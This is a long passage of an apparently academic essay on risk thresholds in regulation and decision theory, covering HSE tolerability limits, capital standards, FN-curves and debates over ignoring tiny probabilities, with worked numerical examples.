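The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two thresholds and treats risks between them differently from risks above or below them. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the following guidelines for the risk of death.

| Risk of death per year | Role | Total risk if it stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest tolerable risk for workers | 3.9% over a 40-year career |
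| 1 in 10,000 | Highest tolerable risk for the public | 0.8% over 80 years |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable at or below this level | 0.008% over 80 years |

HSE normally rules out an activity above the upper limit, whatever its benefits. Between the limits, an employer must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable in this sense even if some of the people exposed to it have not agreed to it.

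The one-in-a-million figure comes partly from comparison with other risks. HSE points out that people accept risks of this size or larger when they fly or use gas and electricity, and that the average person's background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year. The upper limits come more from negotiation. HSE first suggested them for nuclear power stations, and says that they reflect international agreements and were set with the hardest activities to control in mind. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because others impose the risk on the public.

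HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related trades, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Most of the protection evidently came from other rules, such as the duty to keep reducing risks. A farm employer who maximized output subject only to the 1 in 1,000 limit could expose workers to about 13 times the average risk in that sector and still comply.

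An average risk can also be acceptable while some people face much higher risks. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million across Great Britain, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than average.

Employers could get around a limit on each person's risk by replacing workers before anyone had been exposed for long. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as someone in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week.

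HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and warned that its numbers were guidelines to interpret with common sense. Companies have nevertheless widely adopted them as their own targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that many of these companies misunderstand the numbers. The general approach has lasted, however. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, puts tolerability at the centre of the framework it sets out in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making (RIRDM)*, and in June 2025 HSE said that it was moving its own framework to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

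### Insurance and banking conventions

Financial regulators set capital requirements for thousands of firms, so they need a threshold that every firm can apply in the same way. The EU's Solvency II Directive of 2009 requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next year, which means at most a 1-in-200 chance of ruin.

No insurer has 200 years of relevant data, so the calculation depends heavily on a model. If losses follow a normal distribution, the insurer needs capital for a loss 2.58 standard deviations worse than average. Raising the requirement from 99.5% to 99.9% would increase that buffer by 20%, to 3.09 standard deviations. With a fatter-tailed model, the increase would be larger.

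A common standard lets the regulator see which insurers are weaker than others, even if the model gets the true chance of ruin wrong. Similarly, the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that the Dutch standardized their risk calculations for industrial accidents because they thought it more important for results to be comparable than to be correct in absolute terms. That is a good reason to adopt a convention for ranking many similar firms or factories, but it is of little help to a planner who needs to know whether one civilization will survive.

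The one-year horizon also makes the standard look stricter than it is. An insurer that stays exactly at the limit has a 95.1% chance of surviving ten years and a 60.6% chance of surviving 100. A 99% survival target over a century would allow only about one-fiftieth of the annual risk that the standard allows. The laxer standard may be sensible for insurance, because another company or the state can take over a failed insurer's policies.

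The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, used to base capital requirements for trading losses on value at risk at 99%. It replaced this with expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. The Committee chose 97.5% to keep the requirement at broadly the same level. For a normal distribution, the old measure equals 2.33 standard deviations and the new one 2.34.

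Expected shortfall at 97.5% and value at risk at 99% differ when large losses are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed model, the expected shortfall is 11% higher. The Basel Committee had a good reason to change measures, since value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. But it chose 97.5% to match the strictness of the old 99% threshold, so justifying the new percentage requires justifying the old one.

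### Working back from costs

A planner can also choose a limit by looking at what it costs to meet. Suppose the cheapest ways of reducing the risk of ruin have the following costs.

| Limit on the risk of ruin | Cost of meeting it | Extra cost of removing another 0.1 percentage points | Implied value of avoiding certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 0.47 | About 470 |
| 1% | 18 | 2 | 2,000 |
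| 0.5% | 36 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 0.2% | 90 | 90 | 90,000 |

Cutting the risk of ruin from 1.0% to 0.9%, or by one chance in 1,000, costs 2 units. At that rate, avoiding certain ruin would cost 2 / 0.001 = 2,000 units. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit, and it is the Lagrange multiplier from the discussion of dominance constraints. A planner who stops at 1% behaves as if avoiding certain ruin is worth no more than about 2,000 units.

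The planner must also value it at no less than about 1,640 units, because the previous step, from 1.1% to 1.0%, cost 1.64. Now suppose a second planner has no limit at all, values avoiding ruin at 1,800 units, and minimizes

cost + 1,800 × probability of ruin.

The total is 18 + 18 = 36 for the plan with a 1% risk and about 36.2 for the plans with 0.9% and 1.1% risks, so the second planner also picks the 1% plan. If the first planner chose the limit by deciding how much safety was worth buying, an expected-value calculation could have used that judgment directly.

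The two planners respond differently when costs change. If every reduction in risk becomes four times as expensive, the first planner keeps the risk at 1%, pays 72 units, and now has a shadow price of 8,000. The second keeps the value at 1,800, pays 36 units, and lets the risk rise to 2%. Which response is better depends on whether the planner has more confidence in the limit or in the price.

Shadow prices can reveal inconsistencies between limits. If one ministry's limit implies a value of 500 units for avoiding ruin and another's implies 90,000, moving money from the second to the first would reduce the total risk at no extra cost. But a shadow price applies only to small changes in risk around the limit, so a price of 2,000 units does not mean that the planner would accept certain ruin in return for 2,000 units. Prices also do not always reproduce a set of limits, as the coin toss between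 two unacceptable plans showed.

Nuclear regulators used prices alongside limits. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed making reactors safer even when their risks were already below its upper limits, as long as an improvement cost no more than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted or $5 million per early death. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested $100 per person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem of exposure for one person), which it said was equivalent to $1 million per life saved. The NRC adopted $1,000 per person-rem for trial use in 1983, or $10 million per life at the Forum's conversion rate, and the explicit prices made this tenfold disagreement easy to see.

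Costs also help explain why regulators treat new projects more strictly than old ones. Refusing permission costs less than rebuilding a plant or moving people out, so a regulator who valued every life equally could still set a stricter limit for new projects. HSE advises against most significant new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death there would be above 10 in a million a year, although it can tolerate up to 100 in a million for members of the public at existing sites. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a similar gap in the Netherlands, with limits of 1 in a million for new facilities and 10 in a million for existing ones.

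### Accident frequency against number of deaths

None of the limits on individual risk separates one accident that kills 100 people from 100 accidents that kill one person each. Regulators who care about the difference use an FN-curve. For each number of deaths n, the curve gives F(n), the frequency per year of accidents that kill n people or more. The regulator draws a criterion line C(n), and a site passes if

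F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n.

This is the closest thing in regulation to a constraint on a whole outcome distribution. It works like the envelope constraint on harvests, but applies to deaths instead of missing tonnes. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version, which limited the frequency of reactor accidents according to how much radioactive iodine they released.

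The Dutch line for hazardous sites sets the maximum frequency at 1 in 1,000 a year divided by the square of the number of deaths. The UK has published only one point. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table extends this point to other sizes of accident by assuming that the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles.

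| Deaths, at least | Dutch line, per year | UK point, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times as strict as the UK point. This comparison slightly understates the UK's strictness, because the UK point marks where risk becomes intolerable and operators still have to reduce risks below it.

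The UK point has a political origin. Parliament discussed official reports on the risk that industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, posed to people living nearby. After some improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that decision. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

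The Dutch line differs from the extended UK line in slope as well as height. The UK line allows accidents that kill n people at a frequency proportional to 1/n, so a site with only one possible accident is allowed the same average number of deaths per year whatever the size of that accident. Under the Dutch line, the average yearly deaths allowed from an accident that kills 1,000 people are only a hundredth of those allowed from one that kills ten.

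Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, works out what the steeper slope implies about the value of a life. Suppose preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of 2, as in the Dutch line, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 700 million francs, and each death in one that kills 1,000 counts as 7 billion. The larger accident would cost 7 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is below 100 trillion.

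A large accident can do harm beyond the deaths it causes, for example by destroying a town or ending public support for an industry. Høj recommends estimating such effects directly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope. The US advisory committee's 1980 proposal used a much weaker aversion to large accidents, with a coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is an exponent, as the slope is, 1,000 early deaths count as about 4,000, compared with a million under a slope of 2.

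### Evans and Verlander's objections

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are also inconsistent. A restatement by Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, sets out the proof. It begins by measuring how intolerable a site is:

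v = the largest value of F(n) / C(n) over all n.

A site passes if v is at most 1. The test therefore depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it, so being much safer everywhere else does not help a site pass.

Take the line 0.01/n and two sites. The first has only one possible accident, which kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, so it causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. The second site can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve touches the line at every point. We can find its average by adding up F(n) over all n, because an accident that kills k people appears in exactly k terms of the sum. This gives

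0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075 deaths a year.

Both sites have v = 1, although the second averages 7.5 times as many deaths, as Høj points out. If the accident at the first site became 10% more frequent, that site would fail the test with an average of 0.011 deaths a year, while the second would still pass with 0.075.

The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator judges two sites together. Evans and Verlander require that if each site is just tolerable on its own, the pair should be just tolerable when judged against the sum of the two lines. A limit on average harm always meets this condition, because the average harm from the pair is the sum of the averages for each site.

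Their counterexample uses a much less strict line, 1/n, to keep the arithmetic simple. An accident kills 10 people at Site 1 once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people at Site 2 once every 100 years.

| | At 10 deaths | At 100 deaths | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1: F(n) / C(n) | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 | 0 / 0.01 = 0 | 1 |
| Site 2: F(n) / C(n) | 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 | 1 |
| Both: F(n) / C(n) | 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 | 0.55 |

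Each site is exactly at its limit, but the pair is well inside the combined limit. Site 1 never has an accident that kills 100 people, so its allowance for accidents of that size is unused and becomes available to site 2 when the sites are pooled. Site 2 likewise leaves part of its allowance at 10 deaths available to site 1.

Two sites that are each intolerable can therefore be tolerable together. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each site would fail with v = 1.5, but the pair would pass with v = 0.825. The earlier coin toss between plans F and G passed for the same reason, since each plan was comfortably below the cap that the other exceeded.

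Companies can exploit this. HSE's 50-death criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls in one location. Two neighbouring companies can each have a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,500 together. If one bought the other, the combined site would exceed the limit even though the buildings were the same.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, the average harm from accidents, with extra weight for large accidents if society minds them more. In a brief reply, HSE acknowledged that FN-curves have drawbacks, but said that "in the absence of much else" they had proved helpful if used sensibly. It also described its criteria as guidelines, to which regulators could add other considerations.

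The answer is reasonable for a first check on a site whose boundaries the regulator has fixed in advance. It is a weak defence of using the lines to compare sites or choose between designs. The example of 0.011 and 0.075 deaths a year shows how badly the test can go wrong in those uses, and average harm is a better guide. Switching to average harm would reduce the number of judgments, but the regulator would still have to choose how much weight to give large accidents and the highest tolerable average.

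### Dividing a budget among several risks

All these methods require human judgment at some point, and people find it difficult to combine risks to survival. A civilization facing several independent dangers must survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people handle such products.

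Participants played the director of an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent risks. For each risk they saw the chance of disaster and how much that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their task was to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

If the present chance of surviving a risk is s, and spending the whole budget on that risk would raise the chance by a, then spending a fraction v of the budget raises it to s + a × v. The best strategy depends on the ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending a fraction v on that risk raises its ratio by v, so the planner keeps spending on it until its ratio equals the next lowest, then funds both risks equally.

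| Risk | Survival now | Improvement from whole budget | Ratio | Best allocation | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $75 million | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40 points | 1 | $25 million | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2 | $0 | 60% |

The overall chance of survival rises from 4.8% to 15%, compared with 12.4% under an equal split. The same amount of money adds as many percentage points against A as against B, but a point raises the overall chance more where survival is less likely. In an example from the paper, raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% is better than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%.

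The results come from 2,072 people who passed a check on their attention and understanding. They correctly gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule with separate weights for the chance of survival and the response to spending. For the 783 people in the first experiment, the weight on the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 when the rule was fitted to the best allocations. The weights on the response to spending were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

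Two other ways of presenting the projects hardly changed allocations. One described each project by how much it raised the chance of avoiding disaster. The other also showed the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is the comparison people need. Of the people who saw these factors, 59% failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

The participants were recruited online from the US public, not from among officials, and the risks were abstract. In the experiment, each extra dollar also did as much good as the last. In practice the first dollars usually do the most good, so an even split is less of a mistake than it was in the experiment.

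The neglect of low survival chances would also matter much less for a civilization close to a 99% target. Survival chances in the experiment could be as low as 1%, but when all of them are above 95%, they differ so little that the best plan is almost always to spend where money removes the most risk, which participants were fairly good at.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. Risk limits also need to be assessed together, because three independent risks that each meet a 99% survival requirement leave a 97% chance of surviving all three. A planner with an overall target of 99% therefore has to check the combined chance of survival.

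## Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

None of the methods in the last section gives one exact threshold. Critics who call the resulting thresholds arbitrary may mean that they are too sharp, that the verdict depends on how people group decisions or describe outcomes, or that a small change in the set of thresholds can reverse the choice. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

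Philosophers have had a related debate about whether a rational person may ignore very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every decision has some positive probability below which an agent need not consider an outcome, because practical norms don't demand infinite precision. Bradley Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His examples include Pascal's Mugging. In one version, a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If there is one chance in a billion that he can and will do it, and billions would die, expected utility favours giving him the wallet.

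Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it up to a limit. A village that ignores risks below 1% treats a 0.9% chance of famine as zero, while one with a 1% risk allowance counts that 0.9% and has only 0.1% left for everything else. Objections to ignoring risks therefore apply only partly to risk allowances.

### The jump at the cut-off

Suppose a planner caps the risk of ruin at 1%. A plan with a 1.00% risk and a benefit of 100 passes, while a plan with a 1.01% risk and a benefit of a million fails. Martin Peterson raised the same problem for ignoring risks below a threshold, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. He asked why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million.

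When the options vary smoothly, it matters little that the exact number has no justification. In the earlier example of the costs of safety, moving the limit from 1% to 1.01% would save about 0.2 units out of 18. The problem is serious when an option just beyond the limit offers a large benefit.

Estimation error makes the cut-off less sharp, since nobody can measure the risk of ruin to a hundredth of a percentage point. If the limit is 1% and estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a plan with a true risk of 1.00% passes half the time and one with a true risk of 1.01% passes 48% of the time. But whether a plan near the limit passes then depends on chance, and the planner still gives up the million whenever the estimate is above the limit.

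A cut-off can also expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who discount small probabilities to zero are vulnerable because they violate the independence axiom. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1% and holds a ticket that gives it a 1.5% chance of $10,000 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails.

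1. Before the toss, the overall chance of winning is 0.75%, so the agent considers the ticket worthless. It pays $1 to swap it for a ticket that pays $100 on heads.
2. If the coin lands heads, the agent is sure of $100. But the original ticket now has a 1.5% chance of winning and an expected value of $150, so the agent pays another $1 to swap back.

The agent ends up with its original ticket and has lost $2 on heads or $1 on tails. Similar trades take money from the planner who capped the risk of ruin at 1%, because that planner preferred Plan L before a coin toss and Plan M after the coin landed heads.

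Kosonen discusses several ways to avoid exploitation, but concludes that this money pump undermines the case for discounting. She adds that much of the argument applies to other views that violate independence. An agent can protect itself by choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it, since it would then refuse the second trade. But it would then have the same problem as the village after a good harvest, when the village's plan depended on a failure that hadn't happened.

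### How people group decisions

Suppose an agency approves any project with at most a 0.1% chance of disaster. If it approves 100 independent projects at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. A company could also split a project with a 2% risk into twenty stages of 0.1% each and get them all approved.

Lundgren and Stefánsson use this to pose a dilemma. They first argue that no single limit suits populations of every size. Peterson thought everyone would agree that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10^12 is negligible, but in a population of 10^20 it would kill about 100 million people. But if the limit depends on the size of the group, somebody has to decide which group to consider.

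Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of death in a country of 10 million people, split equally among 10,000 towns. Each town has a 0.1% chance of at least one death and might reasonably ignore the chemical. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. If each town applies the rule separately, they all ignore a death that is practically certain to happen somewhere in the country. If the regulator decides for everyone, it has to consider the whole population over the long run, including the effects of other chemicals that people may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real regulator can do this.

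Small chances of doing good raise the same problem. A forum *Summary* of Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities and the far future reports her estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If a million people gave $1,000 each and the effect was proportional, each would reduce the risk by 1 in 100 billion. A donor who ignored probabilities below 1 in a million would see no reason to give, although together the donors would reduce the risk by ten times that cut-off.

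A survival target handles grouping better than a rule for ignoring risks, because it covers the whole period. If 100 decisions share a 1% allowance, each may use about 0.01%. The planner doesn't need to foresee every decision and can keep part of the allowance in reserve, which makes the second half of the dilemma less severe. However, somebody still has to divide the allowance among countries and companies that all want a larger share. The planner also mustn't renew the allowance every year, for the same reason that the card player mustn't renew it after every card.

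Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, instead argues that if we group each decision with others in a larger series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive when gains and losses can average out, but much less so when one loss ends the series, as in the card game. Grouping therefore supports maximizing expected value for repeated small stakes and setting a cumulative limit on the risk of ruin.

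### How people describe outcomes

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives an example in which the decision to ignore a risk depends on how the outcomes are described. A man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and he ignores probabilities below 1 in 15,000. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of the houses with asbestos have the blue kind and half the brown, which are equally harmful. He takes the risk into account if he treats asbestos as one outcome, but ignores it if he treats blue and brown asbestos as separate outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000.

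| Description of the danger | Probability | Does he ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue asbestos | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Brown asbestos | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Asbestos of either kind | 1 in 10,000 | No |

Using the most detailed description available would not help him. If he distinguished every possible mixture of dust, each outcome would have a probability below the cut-off, and he would have nothing left to consider. Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some very large number. The game is obviously worth playing, but every possible payoff is too improbable to count.

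*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, tries to fix the method by grouping neighbouring outcomes before discarding the improbable ones. This helps with Pruss's game, but it introduces a new choice, which is how wide the groups should be.

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by abnormality instead of probability. An outcome is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation, as a brake failure would but a losing lottery ticket would not. Finding one kind of asbestos or the other is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind, so dividing the danger into kinds makes no difference. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that some abnormal dangers are common and that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. An extreme concentration of the radioactive gas radon is both more abnormal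 and more harmful than a moderate one, so Smith's rule could ignore the more harmful case.

A chance constraint avoids the asbestos problem because it limits the total probability of failure. If failure means a harvest below 60 tonnes, it makes no difference whether the village lists drought and blight separately. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes tail discounting, a way of ignoring small probabilities that has the same advantage. The agent ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fraction of the probability at each end.

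How outcomes are described still matters when a planner decides what counts as failure. Suppose a plan has a 0.9% chance of extinction and a 0.9% chance of permanent dictatorship. It passes if each has its own 1% allowance and fails if they share one. The planner can at least argue for one grouping over the other, because the choice depends on whether dictatorship is bad enough to be grouped with extinction, whereas the colour of asbestos is irrelevant to how risks should be grouped.

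*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists further problems with excluding improbable states of the world. An agent that excludes them is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same small probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) give the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. A rule that ignores this risk treats the paints as equally good.

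Using the ignored risk to break ties would settle the choice of paint, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that the rule would still lead to a clearly worse choice in more complicated cases. A risk allowance also gives no reason to prefer either paint if both are acceptable. A planner can fix this, as before, by rejecting any plan that is worse than another in some respect and better in none.

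### Moving a threshold slightly

The number and position of the thresholds can matter as much as their sharpness. Suppose the village requires a 95% chance of at least 60 tonnes and can plant millet or sorghum.

| Crop | Possible harvests in tonnes | Average | Chance of at least 60 | Chance of at least 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 59 (6%), 120 (94%) | 116.3 | 94% | 100% |
| Sorghum | 20 (4%), 62 (96%) | 60.3 | 96% | 96% |

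Only sorghum passes. If the village lowered the level by two tonnes, to 58, both crops would pass and millet would rank above sorghum, with a better chance of success and nearly twice the average harvest.

Adding thresholds doesn't help if a plan has to meet them all, because each one is another that a plan can narrowly miss. A further requirement of a 99% chance of at least 30 tonnes correctly rules out sorghum as too dangerous, but millet still fails at 60 tonnes, so the village now has no acceptable crop.

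Using many thresholds makes the choice less arbitrary if the planner averages over them, rather than insisting on each, which makes it more arbitrary. Suppose the village doesn't know exactly how much it needs and considers every amount from 50 to 70 tonnes equally likely. The chance of having enough is 96.7% with millet and 57.6% with sorghum. If the range is 48 to 68 tonnes instead, the chances are 97.3% and 67.2%, so millet is still well ahead. But as Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed, averaging over targets is a form of expected utility, so the village gives up the strict limit that made thresholds attractive.

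A planner who wants to keep strict limits can check whether the exact numbers matter. In the earlier example of six seed mixes, a village that chose the highest average harvest would buy mix 5 with any risk allowance from 4.8% to just under 8%, so it would only have to defend an allowance somewhere in that range, not 5% in particular. If the choice changes several times within the range that seems reasonable, it depends on an exact threshold that nobody has justified.

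### Vague boundaries and conventions

Some writers have tried to find a natural place for the limit. One suggestion is to ignore a risk that people create if it is no larger than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon, are worth reducing. Another suggestion is to ignore risks whose effects nobody could detect. Sven Ove Hansson, as Lundgren and Stefánsson describe his objection, considers substances that each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. Doctors can identify the victims if the background risk is close to zero, but if it is 10%, they can't tell the extra deaths from random variation. The same increase in risk would then be negligible only where people were already in more danger.

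Peterson himself concluded that the limit is vague. Some risks are clearly negligible, others clearly are not, and no sharp line separates them. This is a good answer to anyone who asks why the threshold should be 1% rather than 1.01%. Similarly, some men are certainly bald, even though nobody can say which hair makes the difference. It would be worse to hold that an increase of 0.01 percentage points can never matter, because a planner could then go from a 1% risk of ruin to a 100% risk in 9,900 supposedly harmless steps.

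A vague threshold still leaves a jump, because a planner who has to approve or reject a plan must draw a line somewhere. A graded zone can remove the jump. The planner might accept risks up to 1% freely, then demand a larger benefit for each further increase, with the required benefit growing without limit as the risk approaches 2%. The plan with a 1.01% risk and a benefit of a million would pass easily. HSE's system of two limits, with a duty to keep reducing risks between them, is a rougher version of this. The drawback is that the planner has to choose a whole schedule of required benefits, which again means deciding how much benefit justifies each increase in risk.

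Imprecise evidence is another reason for an approximate cut-off. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence often doesn't support a definite probability for a very improbable event, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The argument applies to the mugger's threat, because nobody could distinguish one chance in a billion from one in a trillion. It doesn't justify a limit of 1%, because we often have enough evidence to distinguish 1% from zero.

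A convention can be justified even if its exact value is not. A country needs some voting age, and 18 is within the reasonable range, so a 17-year-old who is refused a ballot can't fairly complain that 17 would have done equally well. Conventions for risk let firms plan ahead and make it harder for a powerful applicant to bargain for an exception. They can also settle in advance how risks are grouped and described, for instance by limiting the yearly risk from each site and counting every kind of asbestos together.

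This is a strong reply for a regulator with thousands of cases, though people can exploit a fixed grouping, as HSE's rule for neighbouring companies showed. The reply doesn't show that the range is right, and it doesn't help someone who loses a large benefit at the boundary. Terje Aven and a co-author have defended ignoring negligible risks as a useful practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, responded by restating the problem of choosing between local and global application.

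Smith treats the cut-off as an input to the theory and lets people set it by asking which preferences seem rational in particular cases. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in their 2023 paper that if people can always adjust the cut-off, they can exclude more or less whatever they like, so it gives no guidance. This objection holds if the cut-off changes from case to case. But a cut-off that a planner sets using some cases and then keeps for the rest does give guidance, just as a utility function does.

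### The numbers inside expected utility

Defenders of thresholds can point out that expected utility needs contestable numbers too. In the earlier cost example, reducing the risk of ruin to r% cost 18/r units. A planner who values avoiding ruin at V units and minimizes the total of the two costs will choose

r = √(1,800 / V).

| Value of avoiding ruin, in units | Risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
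| 180 | 3.2% |
| 1,800 | 1% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% |
| 1.8 million | 0.03% |

If ruin means extinction, people could easily disagree about V by a factor of 1,000, depending on whether they count only people alive today or also possible future generations. The risk they accept would then differ by a factor of about 32. Someone who calls a 1% limit arbitrary but has no better argument for the value they put on extinction is still relying on an arbitrary choice.

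This answers the objection that the threshold's placement is arbitrary, but not the objection to the jump at the threshold. Suppose the right value of V is 1,800 and an expected-utility planner uses 2,000. The planner picks a risk of 0.95% instead of 1%, and the total cost rises from 36 to 36.05. Even when a small change in V makes such a planner switch to a very different plan, the two plans are almost equally good by the planner's own standard. But a small change in a limit can leave the planner who set it a million units worse off by their own standard.

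Expected utility also avoids the problem of description. Smith proves that splitting an outcome into finer ones never changes the verdict, as long as the utility of the original outcome equals the average utility of its parts.

Expected utility theory with no limit on utility is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. They show that reckless theories conflict with some very plausible dominance principles. Such theories are also "infinity-obsessed", since they rank any chance of an infinite pay-off, however tiny, above any finite pay-off for certain. A planner who rejects cut-offs because they seem arbitrary therefore has to accept these results or put a ceiling on utility, which also requires choosing a number.

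### A limit from background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney derives a limit on tiny probabilities rather than choosing one. The general idea is that rationality requires only that an agent reject any option that another one stochastically dominates. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on utilitarianism.net, discusses this idea under the heading of stochastic dominance as sufficient.

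Dominance seems far too weak if an agent compares only the effects of its own choices. A 2% chance of saving 100 lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because it will probably save nobody. But Tarsney points out that an agent who cares about the total value of the world must add its own effect to the value of everything else that happens, and it is extremely uncertain about that value. The gamble may dominate once the agent compares totals.

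Suppose the value of everything else follows a two-sided exponential distribution with scale b, so that moving b units further from the centre makes an outcome about 2.7 times less likely. The background is independent of the agent's choice. A gamble with probability p of adding v then dominates a sure gain of s, where v is larger than s, exactly when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−v/b)).

The table gives the results for one sure life and a scale of 1,000 lives.

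| Lives the gamble may save | Probability needed for equal expected value | Probability needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

For moderate gambles, dominance leads to almost the same choices as expected value. But however large the prize, the required probability never falls below 1 − e^(−s/b), which is about s/b, or 1 in 1,000 here. If the scale were a million lives, this minimum would be about 1 in a million.

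Below the limit, the agent may accept or decline the gamble. The argument therefore supports Nicholas Smith's claim that people may disregard tiny probabilities, but not Monton's claim that they should. It also makes the jump at the limit less troubling, because falling below the limit only makes a required choice optional and forbids nothing.

The argument has good replies to two other charges, that its verdicts depend on how the outcomes are described and on how the choices are grouped. Dominance depends only on the distribution of totals, so redescribing the outcomes doesn't affect it. Grouping doesn't affect it in this example either, because for n independent copies of the same choice, the lower-tail test raises both sides of the original inequality to the nth power. Taking all the gambles therefore dominates refusing them all exactly when taking one gamble dominates refusing it.

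The argument's weak point is the background distribution, which nobody knows well. Its shape matters as well as its scale. If it were normal, its tails would be too thin for a gamble that might gain nothing to ever dominate a sure gain. The argument also addresses only which small chances can oblige an agent to act. It does not determine whether a civilization should accept a 1% risk of extinction, since that risk may be far above the limit.

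### Robust satisficing

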